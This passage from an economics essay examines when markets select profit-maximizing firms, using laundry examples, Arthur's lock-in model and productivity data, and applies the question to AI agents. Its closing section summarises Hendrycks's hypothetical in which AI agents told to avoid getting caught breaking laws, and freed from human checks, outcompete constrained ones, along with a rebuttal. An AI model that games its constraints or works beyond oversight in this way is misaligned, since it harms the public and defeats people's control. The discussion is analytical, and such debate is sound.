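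Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but real investors face the same difficulty. Someone who thinks a private laundry is overvalued can refuse to invest in it, but usually has no way to bet against it. Beker (2004), in *Are inefficient entrepreneurs driven out of the market?*, similarly found that in an incomplete market, entrepreneurs with inefficient technologies can drive out those with efficient ones, other things being equal.

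Economists are still looking for conditions under which mistakes persist. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses replicator dynamics, in which a strategy gains followers when it pays more than average. Whether bounded rationality persists in this model depends on how the two types of investor affect each other's results and on the difference in the frictions they face. Such models describe copying at least as much as the movement of wealth. In 2008, Blume and Easley doubted that the replicator equation fits real imitation except under very special assumptions, and suspected that economists used it mainly because it was a tradition in game theory.

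The survival index also assumes that the same investors stay in the market forever. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new people with random initial beliefs keep replacing existing ones, and disagreement never ends even though markets are complete. Suppose some investors in each generation overrate the order-filling laundry. They may all earn less than they could have elsewhere, but the laundry can keep raising money as long as new investors who overrate it arrive before the earlier ones are gone.

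## What convex returns and market power do to selection

The main theorems about selection among firms do not cover markets with convex returns, in which a slightly better or larger firm earns a disproportionate reward. Blume and Easley prove that a maximizer drives out a non-maximizer with an equally patient owner, but they assume that revenue is concave in investment, meaning that each additional dollar brings in no more than the one before. Dutta and Radner, who conclude that maximizers are certain to fail, assume decreasing returns to scale.

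### Why the theorems need these assumptions

Blume and Easley's proof compares marginal returns, the revenue from the last dollar invested, because an owner considers that dollar when deciding whether to save or spend. Outsiders usually judge a firm by its average return. If returns are concave, meaning that no dollar brings in more than the one before it, a firm's marginal return can't exceed its average return, so a firm with a lower average return than the maximizer also has a lower marginal return.

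Suppose a maximizing laundry invests $100,000 and gets back $110,000 a year later. Its owner spends $10,000 and reinvests the rest, so the firm stays the same size. A second laundry, whose owner is equally patient, wastes 5 cents of every dollar invested and gets back $105,000. Each dollar saved returns only $1.05, so the owner saves less. With logarithmic preferences, the owner reinvests about $95,500, and after 50 years the firm's capital has fallen below $10,000.

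A third laundry wastes a flat $5,000 a year on a consultant it never uses. It also turns $100,000 into $105,000, but the last dollar invested still returns $1.10. The owner therefore has the same reason to save as the maximizer does, spends only the $5,000 gain each year, and keeps the capital at $100,000 indefinitely. The laundry with proportional waste starts with the same average return but vanishes. The flat fee breaks the concavity assumption because the first few thousand dollars invested only cover the fee, while later dollars earn the full return.

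The technologies in Blume and Easley's model also have constant returns to scale, so a firm never becomes more efficient by growing. Where size does lower costs, a wasteful firm can drive out a careful one. In the earlier example of laundries with a fixed daily cost, washing 400 loads instead of 200 lowered the average cost from $8 to $7. If the larger laundry wastes 50 cents a load, its average cost is still $7.50. At a price of $7.75, the careful smaller laundry loses money and the wasteful one can expand.

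Dutta and Radner assume that additional capital raises a firm's average earnings by less than the interest on that capital, so their maximizer stops building its reserve at b* and pays out the excess. Suppose instead that every retained dollar earned 12 per cent a year, however large the firm became, while investors discounted the future at 10 per cent. A dollar paid out after 50 years would be worth $2.46 today, and one paid out after 100 years would be worth $6.06. Waiting longer would always be better, but an owner who waited forever would pay investors nothing. Dutta and Radner note that without decreasing returns, maximum profit is either infinite or zero. The reserve then has no ceiling, so their reason for expecting the maximizer to fail no longer applies.

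### Larger rewards for the same lead

Economists often model competition for a prize with a formula that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, uses it to give each contestant's chance of winning as a function of everyone's spending. The same formula can describe how two firms divide a market according to their quality. If q₁ and q₂ are the qualities, the first firm's share is

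q₁^r / (q₁^r + q₂^r).

The exponent r sets how steeply rewards rise with relative quality, and the market approaches winner-take-all as r grows. If one laundry is 5 per cent better than its only competitor, it gets 51 per cent of the market at r = 1, 73 per cent at r = 20 and 99 per cent at r = 100.

So far the customers have judged quality perfectly. Now suppose they judge it from a trial wash or a week of reviews, and each laundry's measured quality varies around its true quality with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The difference between the two measurements then has a standard deviation of about 14 per cent, nearly three times the true lead, so the better laundry scores higher only about 64 per cent of the time.

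| Exponent r | Better laundry's share if measurement is perfect | Chance that it comes second in one noisy round | Chance that it gets less than a tenth of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 36% | almost 0 |
| 20 | 73% | 36% | 13% |
| 100 | 99% | 36% | about 30% |
| Winner-take-all | 100% | 36% | 36% |

Raising r changes how much the leader wins without affecting which firm leads, so steeper returns make selection harsher but no more accurate. Better information does improve accuracy. If customers average ten independent rounds before choosing, the better laundry wins about 87 per cent of the time, rising to 99 per cent with 44 rounds.

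In Tullock's original version, the formula gives a probability of winning the whole prize, so a higher exponent r does mean that the stronger contestant wins more reliably. Steep returns and accurate selection can also go together if customers test a supplier more thoroughly before committing all their business to it. But the size of the leader's reward alone does not show how well the market identified the leader.

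Harsh selection can even make the better firm less likely to survive, because it ends the competition early. Suppose two laundries compete in noisy rounds, the winner of each round takes all of that round's business, and a laundry closes once its losses exceed its wins by a set number. If that number is one, the better laundry survives 64 per cent of the time. If it is two, the figure rises to 76 per cent, and if it is five, to 94 per cent. Reserves that let firms survive more losses therefore improve selection, as well as protecting each firm from bad luck.

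### How early luck can become permanent

In the contest, a laundry's true quality stays the same after it wins, but many products become more useful as more people adopt them. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) models buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two such technologies. Half the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Each buyer chooses whichever is best for them at that moment and keeps it.

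Suppose a city's laundry customers choose between two booking apps, A and B. Half of them would pay $6 a month more for A than for B if both were equally popular, while the other half would pay $3 more for B. Each user an app already has makes it worth another $1 a month to the next customer. At first all customers choose their favourite, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A is four users ahead, even customers who favour B choose A, and once B is seven ahead, even those who favour A choose B. The market is then locked in, because every later customer chooses the leading app.

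If the two apps were equally popular, the average customer would value A $1.50 more than B. But B wins 36 per cent of the time, and lock-in takes only 28 customers on average. If each existing user adds only 10 cents to an app's value, lock-in takes about 1,900 customers on average, but B still wins 34 per cent of the time.

A subsidy that would decide the outcome at the start can have no effect later. If the city had paid users of A $5 a month from the first day, every customer would have chosen A. Once B has 100 more users than A, even the customers who naturally favour A are $94 a month better off with B, so a $5 subsidy would not change their choice.

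Lock-in violates the stable ranking premise, since popularity determines which technology is more valuable. It also hides the mistake, because an observer who compared the apps after B had won would find that B was more useful to every customer and might conclude that the market had selected the better one.

Arthur contrasts this with diminishing returns, where each additional user makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good dam sites. Buyers then switch to whichever technology is behind, so the two technologies share the market and early accidents stop mattering.

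One of Arthur's historical examples is the QWERTY layout, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop the bars of his typewriter from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so it survived after the jamming problem had gone. Arthur also suggests that petrol cars beat steam cars partly because of a small lead they gained between 1896 and 1898. Such cases are hard to prove because nobody knows how good the losing technology would have become with the same investment.

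Nobody in the model can correct the mistake, either, because Arthur assumed that the technologies were open to all and that nobody could set their prices strategically. If somebody owned app A, they could offer early customers a discount and expect to recover the cost after winning the market. Critics of lock-in stories argue that costly mistakes should often attract people who can profit from correcting them. For this to happen, somebody must recognize the better technology early and have enough money to back it. The benefits of popularity may also level off, in which case both technologies can survive.

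*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989), the published version of the model, adds that lock-in can become more likely when adopters have rational expectations about what later adopters will choose. If people join B because they expect everyone else to, B may win before it has much of a lead.

### Market power as a shelter

A locked-in winner has market power, meaning it can influence the price it gets. Market power can protect a firm that makes mistakes. Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, modeled a monopolist that buys its inputs in advance and has mistaken beliefs about future costs and demand. Less accurate beliefs lower its long-run profit, but the profit stays positive unless they are extremely erratic.

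In Leoni's model, a monopolist loses this protection when competitors enter and at least one of them predicts accurately. The monopolist must then become accurate too, or its profit tends to zero and the most accurate firm gains the market power. Enke had exempted isolated monopolies from his argument, and the model supports that exemption until an accurate competitor enters.

### How a firm can get ahead by earning less

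Market power also lets a firm hurt its competitors. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's conclusion can fail when a firm gives up some of its own profit and costs its competitors even more. Schaffer calls this spiteful behaviour, a term from biology. The firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximized its profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

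Suppose two firms make and sell the same product at no cost, and the price in dollars is 100 minus their total output. If each produces 33.3 units, the price is $33.30 and both earn $1,111. Neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm raises its output to 50 units, the price falls to $16.70. That firm now earns $833 and its competitor earns $556. The firm that expanded loses $278, and its competitor loses twice as much.

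Whether this helps the aggressive firm survive depends on how much each firm must earn to stay in business. With rent of $700 each, both firms were comfortably profitable before the change, but afterwards the aggressive firm makes $133 while its competitor loses $144. If the rent is $900, both lose money, and the firm with the larger reserve lasts longer. If neither pays rent, both survive, but the aggressive firm has more profit to reinvest.

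A patient profit maximizer might behave the same way. If its competitor closes, a firm that keeps producing 50 units can sell them at $50 each and earn $2,500, the highest profit a monopolist can make in this market, so giving up $278 for a few months could be a good investment. Schaffer's argument counts most clearly against Friedman when a firm's rule is to maximize its current profit. It also applies to firms that expand for reasons unrelated to profit, such as a laundry whose owner wants it to be the biggest in town, because selection can favour them even if nobody plans a monopoly.

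Leininger explains that, in general, when selection depends on how firms compare with one another, the surviving behaviour is what a firm would choose if it were maximizing the difference between its own profit and its competitors' average profit. In the example, an output of 50 units maximizes this difference whatever the other firm produces.

The same behaviour can spread by copying. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, modelled a fixed number of firms that tend to imitate whoever is doing best and occasionally experiment. In the long run, all of them choose the output that would maximize profit if they had no influence on the price. This is the Walrasian outcome, which textbooks predict for a market with very many small firms.

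In the two-firm example, the competitor sees that the firm producing 50 units earns more and copies it. The price falls to zero and neither earns anything. If one of them then cuts its output back to 33.3 units, its profit rises from nothing to $556, but the other firm's profit rises to $833. An imitator copies whichever firm earns more, so it returns to 50 units. The firms have reached the price that Enke's argument predicts, but by following a rule that led them away from higher profits. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper 2001) extended the result to other situations, including the overuse of shared resources and contests for political favours.

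Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, found that in theory the Walrasian result fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly. Every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount then occurs some of the time. But when they tested this in experiments, the Walrasian outcome still predicted the results well.

Increasing returns change the outcome again once firms can enter and leave. *From walrasian oligopolies to natural monopoly* (Alós Ferrer, Ania Martínez and Vega-Redondo, 1997) models firms that imitate one another, learn from their own experience and try small changes. With decreasing returns and some fixed cost, the market fills with firms that behave as textbook theory predicts. With increasing returns, a single profit-maximizing monopolist remains. The survivor maximizes profit, as Friedman claimed, but the market is no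 longer competitive. The monopolist has no competitors to imitate or fall behind, so it naturally judges what works by its own profit.

Convex returns make aggressive competition more expensive. Suppose two laundries compete for a hotel contract worth $100,000, and Tullock's formula gives each one's chance of winning according to what it spends on its bid. At r = 1, profit maximizers would each spend $25,000, while firms selected for relative profit would each spend $50,000. At r = 1.5, these amounts rise to $37,500 and $75,000. The second pair of firms therefore spends $150,000 competing for a $100,000 contract, and each loses $25,000 on average. (With two contestants, these formulas hold only up to r = 2.)

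Leininger argues that such spending is not excessive if the winner's gain comes from the losers. With two firms, winning then brings in $100,000 and losing costs $100,000, so winning is worth $200,000 more than losing. This assumption fits a fight over each other's existing customers better than a competition for a new contract.

### Owners who do not tell their managers to maximize profit

A profit-maximizing owner can also benefit from a manager who does not maximize profit. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, discusses a model by John Vickers in which owners first choose their managers' goals and the managers then choose output. A manager who cares about sales as well as profit produces more. If the other firm's manager knows this, their best response is to produce less.

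In the two-firm market, an owner could appoint a manager whose goal leads to an output of 50 units. If the competitor keeps producing 33.3, the aggressive firm earns $833 as before. But a competitor that expects 50 units does best by cutting its output to 25. The aggressive firm then earns $1,250, more than the $1,111 it would have earned with a profit-maximizing manager. The other owner has the same incentive, though, and when both choose their managers' goals this way, each firm produces 40 units and earns only $800.

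Ireland found that selection on relative profit can push firms further. Even more aggressive managers can always spread through the market, unless the firms competing directly with one another are a negligible part of the population whose results everyone compares.

An AI agent can take the manager's role here. An owner may earn more profit by telling the agent to maximize sales than by telling it to maximize profit. However, this works only if competitors know the agent's goal and believe that it will last. Since an agent's instructions are easy to change, competitors have little reason to cut their output in response.

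A known cap has the opposite effect on competitors. If one firm's agent never sells more than 25 units, the other firm maximizes its profit by expanding to 37.5 units. The capped firm then earns $938 and its competitor $1,406. If both agents have the same cap, each firm earns $1,250, which is more than each would earn if both maximized profit without a cap. The cap therefore costs a firm profit because its competitor is free to expand. If neither firm expands, customers pay higher prices.

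### Developers compete in one market, deployers in many

Hurting a competitor helps a firm's relative position only if the harm falls on the firms that matter for selection. Ireland studied firms that compete in separate markets but copy the most successful behaviour they see anywhere. An aggressive laundry in one city lowers the profits of its local competitor, but not those of laundries elsewhere. If the aggressive laundry earns less than laundries in other cities, firms will copy those laundries instead.

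The two-firm example shows how quickly the effect fades. Suppose each city has two laundries facing the same demand as before, and all the laundries compare profits across cities. Ireland's formula gives these results:

| Number of cities | Output per laundry | Profit per laundry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | $938 |
| 10 | 33.9 | $1,091 |
| Very many | 33.3 | $1,111 |

With ten cities, selection already favours nearly the same output that ordinary profit maximizers would choose. Ireland also considered firms that refuse to copy anyone who is losing money. If laundries have fixed costs that would make aggressive competition unprofitable, selection among such firms stops where profit reaches zero.

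AI developers are closer to the one-city case. They sell to many of the same customers, so a price cut by one directly affects the others. Their returns may also be convex. A developer pays the large cost of training a model once and can then offer that model to every customer, as far as its computing capacity allows. A slightly better model could therefore win a much larger share of sales. Still, no developer has yet taken the whole market, since Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models to businesses.

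Most deployers face flatter returns. A laundry that is 5 per cent better than its competitor needs more vans, machines and staff before it can serve the whole city, and even then it gains no customers in the next city. Andon Labs' agent Luna runs a shop in San Francisco that leases space in one neighbourhood, so its success takes few customers from shops elsewhere. But some deployers face winner-take-all competition, such as companies bidding for a single contract or laundries on a booking app that recommends only one of them.

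Strongly convex returns among developers therefore need not produce strong selection among deployers, and could weaken it. If one developer won the whole market, every laundry that used an AI agent would use the same model. Any limit the developer had trained into the model would apply to all those laundries, so none could take customers from the others by using a less restricted one.

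## How fast and how accurately markets select among ordinary firms

Most companies that deploy AI agents compete in ordinary markets, where a slightly better firm wins slightly more business. In these markets, the selection argument depends heavily on its sixth premise, that there is enough time and little enough luck for better firms to win out.

### How long selection takes

Suppose a market contains only order-filling laundries and profit-raising laundries, and x is the order-filling type's share of all capital. Let s be the growth rate of the order-filling type minus that of the profit-raising type. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the share changes:

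dx/dt = s · x(1 − x).

If the order-filling laundries grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly than the others, s is −0.05. They lose 1.25 points of market share a year when they hold half the market, 0.45 points when they hold a tenth, and 0.05 points when they hold a hundredth. Selection slows as it nears completion because a type with a small share has little left to lose.

The ratio of the two types' capital changes at a constant proportional rate. When one type falls from 50 per cent of the market to 1 per cent, the ratio of its capital to the other's falls from 1 to 1/99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the fall takes about 4.6 divided by the growth gap.

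| Growth gap per year | Years to fall from 50% to 10% | Years to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 220 | 460 |
| 5 points | 44 | 92 |
| 10 points | 22 | 46 |
| 50 points | 4.4 | 9.2 |

These gaps are in growth, not profit. If the profit-raising laundries earn 5 points more on their capital but pay half of the extra profit to their owners, the growth gap is 2.5 points and the fall to 1 per cent takes 184 years. The market would have to stay much the same throughout, with the same type of firm always ahead.

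### Luck in one firm and in many

Real firms grow unevenly. Suppose a profit-raising laundry outgrows an order-filling one by an average of 5 points a year, but the gap varies independently each year with a standard deviation of 30 points. After t years, the profit-raising laundry's expected lead is 5t points. The standard deviation of that lead is 30√t points, because good and bad years partly cancel. The order-filling laundry has about a 30 per cent chance of being ahead after ten years. It still has about a 16 per cent chance after 36 years, when the expected lead equals one standard deviation.

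Selection among many firms can be much more accurate. If the market has 100 laundries of each type, all the same size and with independent luck, the standard deviation of the gap between the two types' average growth is only 3 points. The better type's expected lead equals one standard deviation of luck after about four months. The market could therefore select reliably between the two types even if each laundry's fate depended largely on chance. It could also be far more accurate than a single decisive contest, which the better firm often loses.

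This averaging works less well when a few firms dominate. If one large laundry accounts for half of each type's capital and many tiny ones share the rest, the standard deviation is about 15 points, and the expected lead takes nine years to match it. Averaging does not reduce the effect of luck that hits a whole type at once, such as a rise in wages that hurts every hand laundry.

Luck can also explain why some firms last so long. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians form pairs and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead and the scores are level again. Half the pairs finish on the second toss. But Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so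 after a thousand. (The chance that a pair is still playing after n tosses is about √(2/πn), which gives slightly lower figures of 78 and 8.)

None of these players has any skill, yet the longer a pair has played, the safer it seems. A pair that has played for ten years has an even chance of playing for another thirty. Similarly, if old laundries rarely close, experience may be the reason, but chance could produce the same pattern. Alchian concluded that a hundred years in business proves nothing about a firm's foresight unless one knows how many firms started and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were. To separate skill from luck, economists need records of many firms, including those that closed.

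### How far apart firms in the same industry are

If selection were fast and accurate, firms that make the same product should be about equally productive, because less productive ones would have shrunk or closed. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) surveyed the evidence and found large gaps almost everywhere. In the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Fox and Smeets found that this ratio averaged 3.27 across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in workers' skills or in prices that the data do not capture.

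Studies find that 60 to 80 per cent of a plant's lead typically remains a year later, which means the lead halves in 1.4 to 3.1 years. Syverson describes the gaps as persistent, but they are not very persistent compared with the time selection needs. If the profit-raising laundries start with a growth advantage of 5 points that shrinks by a fifth every year, the advantages add up to only 25 points over all future years. The order-filling laundries' share then falls from 50 per cent to 44 and stops there. This calculation probably exaggerates the fading, because errors in one year's measurements make a plant's lead look less durable than it is, and part of the lead may be permanent.

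Productivity gaps could also persist because something prevents the better firms from expanding. In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, Hsieh and Klenow (2008) give the example of two firms with identical technology. One gets cheap loans from a state bank through political connections, while the other borrows at high rates from informal lenders. The first firm keeps using capital that would produce more in the second.

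They measured such problems by revenue productivity, the revenue a plant earns from a given amount of capital and labour. In their model, a more efficient plant expands and its price falls until its revenue productivity matches that of every other plant in its industry. Any remaining gap between plants shows that capital and labour have not moved to where they would earn the most.

Hsieh and Klenow used data on about 40,000 Indian plants a year, 100,000 to 200,000 Chinese firms, and more than 160,000 US plants in each census. Revenue productivity at the 90th percentile was 5.0 times that at the 10th in India in 1994, 4.9 times in China in 2005 and 3.3 times in the United States in 1997. They estimated that allocating capital and labour as efficiently as the United States did would raise manufacturing productivity by 30 to 50 per cent in China and 40 to 60 per cent in India. Even in the United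 States, eliminating the gaps in revenue productivity would have raised manufacturing productivity by 30 to 43 per cent.

These estimates count measurement error as misallocation, as Hsieh and Klenow acknowledge, and leave out the cost of moving workers and machines. But some of the gaps follow a pattern that random errors would not produce. Revenue productivity was 41 per cent lower in Chinese state-owned plants than in private domestic ones, as if subsidies were keeping unprofitable plants open. Allocation can also improve over time, as it did in China, where better allocation added about 2 per cent a year to manufacturing productivity between 1998 and 2005. India showed no such improvement between 1987 and 1994.

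Even accurate selection need not favour the most efficient producers, because profit also depends on the prices firms can charge. Suppose one laundry washes 12 loads an hour and charges $8 a load, while another washes 10 but can charge $10 because it is next to a hotel. The second is less efficient but takes in $100 an hour, compared with $96 for the first. If their hourly costs are equal, selection by profit favours the second.

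In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated physical productivity from revenue productivity in about a dozen industries with nearly uniform products. Backus (2019) reports in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* that they found that differences in demand for individual plants' output strongly affected survival even in these industries. An AI agent that wins hotel contracts could therefore do more for a laundry's survival than one that saves detergent.

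### Whether more productive firms grow faster

According to the replicator equation, firms with a lasting advantage should keep growing faster than their competitors. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, using data on 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2000 to 2007.

They first divided each industry's productivity growth into improvement within firms and movement of workers between firms. Suppose two laundries employ 50 workers each. Each worker washes 10 loads an hour at the first laundry and 12 at the second. A year later, workers at both laundries wash one more load an hour, and five workers have moved from the first laundry to the second. The average per worker has risen by 1.1 loads an hour, from 11 to 12.1. Improvement within the laundries accounts for 1.0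 of the increase, and the movement of workers for 0.1, or 9 per cent.

In the median industry, the movement of workers between firms contributed 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in the United Kingdom and −1 per cent in Germany, where workers moved, on balance, towards less productive firms. Selection did not look consistently stronger in the United States and the United Kingdom, whose markets are less regulated.

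Dosi and colleagues then examined how well productivity predicted the growth of firms' sales. It explained from 14 per cent of the variation in the United Kingdom to 19 per cent in France, and they concluded that selection is weak. But a factor can explain little of the variation in growth and still determine which type of firm prevails. In the example with a 5-point gap and 30 points of noise, a laundry's type explains only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in yearly growth when the two types are equally common. The order-filling type would still fall from half of the market to 1 per cent in about 92 years if there were enough independent firms.

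Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the replicator equation. In the typical industry, a firm's sales growth was about 0.2 percentage points higher for each 1 per cent of extra productivity that year, but about 0.2 points lower for each 1 per cent of extra productivity the year before. A firm that becomes 10 per cent more productive and stays that way therefore gains about 2 per cent in sales in the first year, after which the two effects cancel and it grows no faster than before. Changes in productivity, rather than differences in its level, accounted for nearly all of the explained variation in growth.

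If laundries behaved like these manufacturers, a cap that made the order-filling laundry 10 per cent less productive would reduce its sales by about 2 per cent once, rather than making it fall further behind every year. The true effect could be even smaller, since Dosi and colleagues expected factors missing from their data, such as research spending, to make productivity look more important than it was. However, an effect of productivity levels too small to detect in eight years of data could still matter over a century.

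Assuming 30 points of noise also seems reasonable given the data. The standard deviation of yearly growth within an industry ranged from about 20 per cent in France to 40 per cent in the United Kingdom. If two firms grow independently, the standard deviation of the gap between their yearly growth rates is then about 28 points in France and 57 in the United Kingdom. At 57 points, a 5-point advantage would take 128 years to match one standard deviation of luck.

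Market selection seems weakest at the step from profit to growth. In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Secchi and co-authors (2010) found that more efficient Italian and French firms earned persistently higher profits, but that productivity and profitability had little connection with growth. The fitness match premise fails in such a market.

Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used corporate tax records and found that firms with mid-range labour productivity expanded their fixed assets faster than both the least and the most productive firms.

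*Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion* (Kondziella, 2026) finds that Swedish firms of the same age became more unequal in size between 1997 and 2017, but only among older firms. A model in which permanent productivity gaps widen reproduces this pattern, while models with cheaper expansion or higher barriers to entry do not. In this explanation, more productive firms outgrow the others, but the difference takes years to show.

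### Why growth responds less than it used to

In the United States, selection through firms' growth seems to have weakened. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that firms' employment now responds less to their productivity, even though productivity changes have become more varied.

Europe shows a similar decline. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 19 countries over the past two decades, mostly covering firms with at least 20 employees. Job reallocation is the number of jobs added by growing firms plus the number lost by shrinking firms, as a share of all jobs. If two laundries employ 100 people each, and one hires ten while the other loses ten, the rate is 10 per cent. The rate fell in every country, by 21 per cent on average, and the movement of sales between firms declined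 by a similar amount.

Reallocation can fall without selection weakening, if firms have fewer new advantages to exploit. Biondi and colleagues found that productivity changes had become more alike across European firms. But in many countries employment also responded less to a given productivity change, and in German manufacturing this weaker response explained about 40 per cent of the decline in reallocation. The Productivity Institute describes a similar loss of responsiveness in the United Kingdom, where productivity gaps between firms have widened considerably since 2007.

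One possible reason, also from the German data, is that when firms became more productive, they increasingly raised the margin between price and cost and shifted towards methods that need less labour. A laundry that cuts its cost from $8 to $7 a load but keeps charging $10 earns more without taking customers from its competitors, and the price does not fall as Enke's argument requires.

### Whether entry and exit do the work

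Studies of firm growth may miss much of the selection, because markets also select when firms open and close. Dosi and colleagues could not distinguish a firm that had closed from one with missing records, and Biondi and colleagues excluded entering and exiting firms from their measure. About half of new firms close within five years, according to research that Dosi and colleagues cite.

Closures can speed up selection. Suppose the surviving order-filling laundries grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly than the surviving profit-raising ones, and closures remove 8 per cent of the order-filling type's capital each year and 5 per cent of the profit-raising type's. The gap in growth is then 8 points, and the order-filling type falls from half of the market to 1 per cent in 57 years, compared with 92 without closures.

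Entry can have the opposite effect if some new owners keep choosing the less successful rule. Suppose newcomers take over 2 per cent of the market each year, displacing both types in proportion to their size, and half of the newcomers are order-filling laundries. With a growth gap of 5 points, the order-filling share settles at about 16 per cent. A market can therefore have many openings and closures without eliminating either type.

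Data on firms' survival support the selection argument more than data on their growth do. More productive firms are more likely to survive, a finding Syverson calls robust across countries, periods and industries. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, studied selection through both growth and survival among new US firms. They found that growth depended mainly on changes in relative productivity, as in the earlier study, but that more productive firms survived more often.

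Two of their other findings weaken this support. Relative profitability had no significant effect on survival, although Friedman's argument is that markets select firms by profit. Differences in productivity and profitability also explained only a modest part of the variation in exit rates. As with growth, a modest part could still matter over a long time, but it means many productive new firms close and many unproductive ones survive.

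### Competition that improves firms without replacing them

Even when firms in competitive markets are more productive, selection may not be the reason. Suppose three concrete plants produce 8, 10 and 12 cubic yards per hour of work. If competition closes the worst plant, selection raises the average from 10 to 11. But if competition instead leads every plant to learn to produce one more yard per hour, the average also rises to 11.

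Backus tested which of these explains the higher productivity of competitive markets, using US census data on ready-mix concrete from 1982, 1987 and 1992. Concrete begins to harden in the truck, so plants compete only with others nearby, and the country has hundreds of separate markets. The product is also nearly uniform and the census recorded output in cubic yards, so price differences could not distort the measure of productivity. About a third of the plants disappeared from one census to the next, so selection had plenty of opportunity to operate.

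Backus tested in three ways whether competition raises productivity through selection. He checked whether more competitive markets shift more business to their most productive plants. He modelled each plant's decision to close, to separate the effect of losing weak plants from improvement in the plants that stayed open. He also checked whether competition raised productivity mainly at the bottom of the range, as it should if it worked by removing the worst plants. None of the tests showed stronger selection in more competitive markets, and all suggested that competition made plants more productive directly.

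Earlier research had found selection among concrete plants, with less productive ones more likely to close. Backus's results concern only whether competition strengthened that tendency. Concrete is a single industry with an unusually simple product, though he offers some evidence that the result extends to other industries.

The concrete plants in more competitive markets seemed to specialize more and devote more resources to management. Syverson's survey lists management as a possible cause of productivity gaps and cites work by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen on managerial practices. Competition could improve a badly managed firm because its owners can compare its results with those of similar firms nearby, and its managers have more reason to cut costs to avoid bankruptcy. Backus also cites research on the US cement industry, where plants renegotiated their work rules and contracts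 after imports surged in the 1980s.

Owners of laundries with capped AI agents could respond to competition in the same way, by lifting the caps. The replicator equation's estimate of 92 years applies only if they leave the caps in place.

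## What selection would act on in a market of AI agents

The 92-year estimate is for one type of laundry displacing another. The instructions that make an AI agent stop at a cap can spread or disappear much faster than the laundries that use them. A prediction about selection among AI agents therefore depends on whether companies, models or instructions are spreading.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish agents

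In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition among companies and armed forces will tend to produce selfish AI agents, even if some developers build unselfish ones. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions do not require genes, so they can apply to ideas, products or software.

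Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies will adapt agents to different jobs, which creates variation. Developers will base new agents on old ones, which provides retention. Fitness will differ because buyers will adopt accurate and efficient agents sooner than other agents.

He then tells a hypothetical story about why selfish agents would spread. Companies give their agents goals together with constraints such as "don't break the law", but a less responsible company writes "don't get caught breaking the law". After the agents have gone months without a mistake, companies stop checking their work to save money. They replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals and give the agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business. Agents with weaker constraints usually do better because they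 have every option the other agents have and some extra ones, so competitors copy them. A new version of an agent may take only minutes to produce, so many generations can pass in a short time.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that spreads an agent's own design to the detriment of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, if a laundry's bookings stop whenever its agent is off, the owner will hesitate to replace it, and the agent's design will stay in use longer.

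Lewontin's conditions are weaker than the six premises behind Friedman's conclusion. They ensure that some trait will spread, but not that the trait is selfishness or profit maximization. The argument that either of these will spread depends on the claim about extra options. That claim assumes that agents can tell when they would get away with breaking a rule, and that customers and regulators do not punish the companies that use these agents.

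Hendrycks also cites the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up a safety property for better performance. It is weaker evidence about selfishness, since a system can be opaque without working against anyone.

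### Breeders and runaway agents

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing those that attack people or preventing them from reproducing. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then a narrower one, blind selection, to predict that AI will be selfish. When people decide which AI systems to copy, the result depends on what those people want. The result can still be dangerous, because some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want lethal AI.

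Boudry and Friederich add that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand less about how it works.

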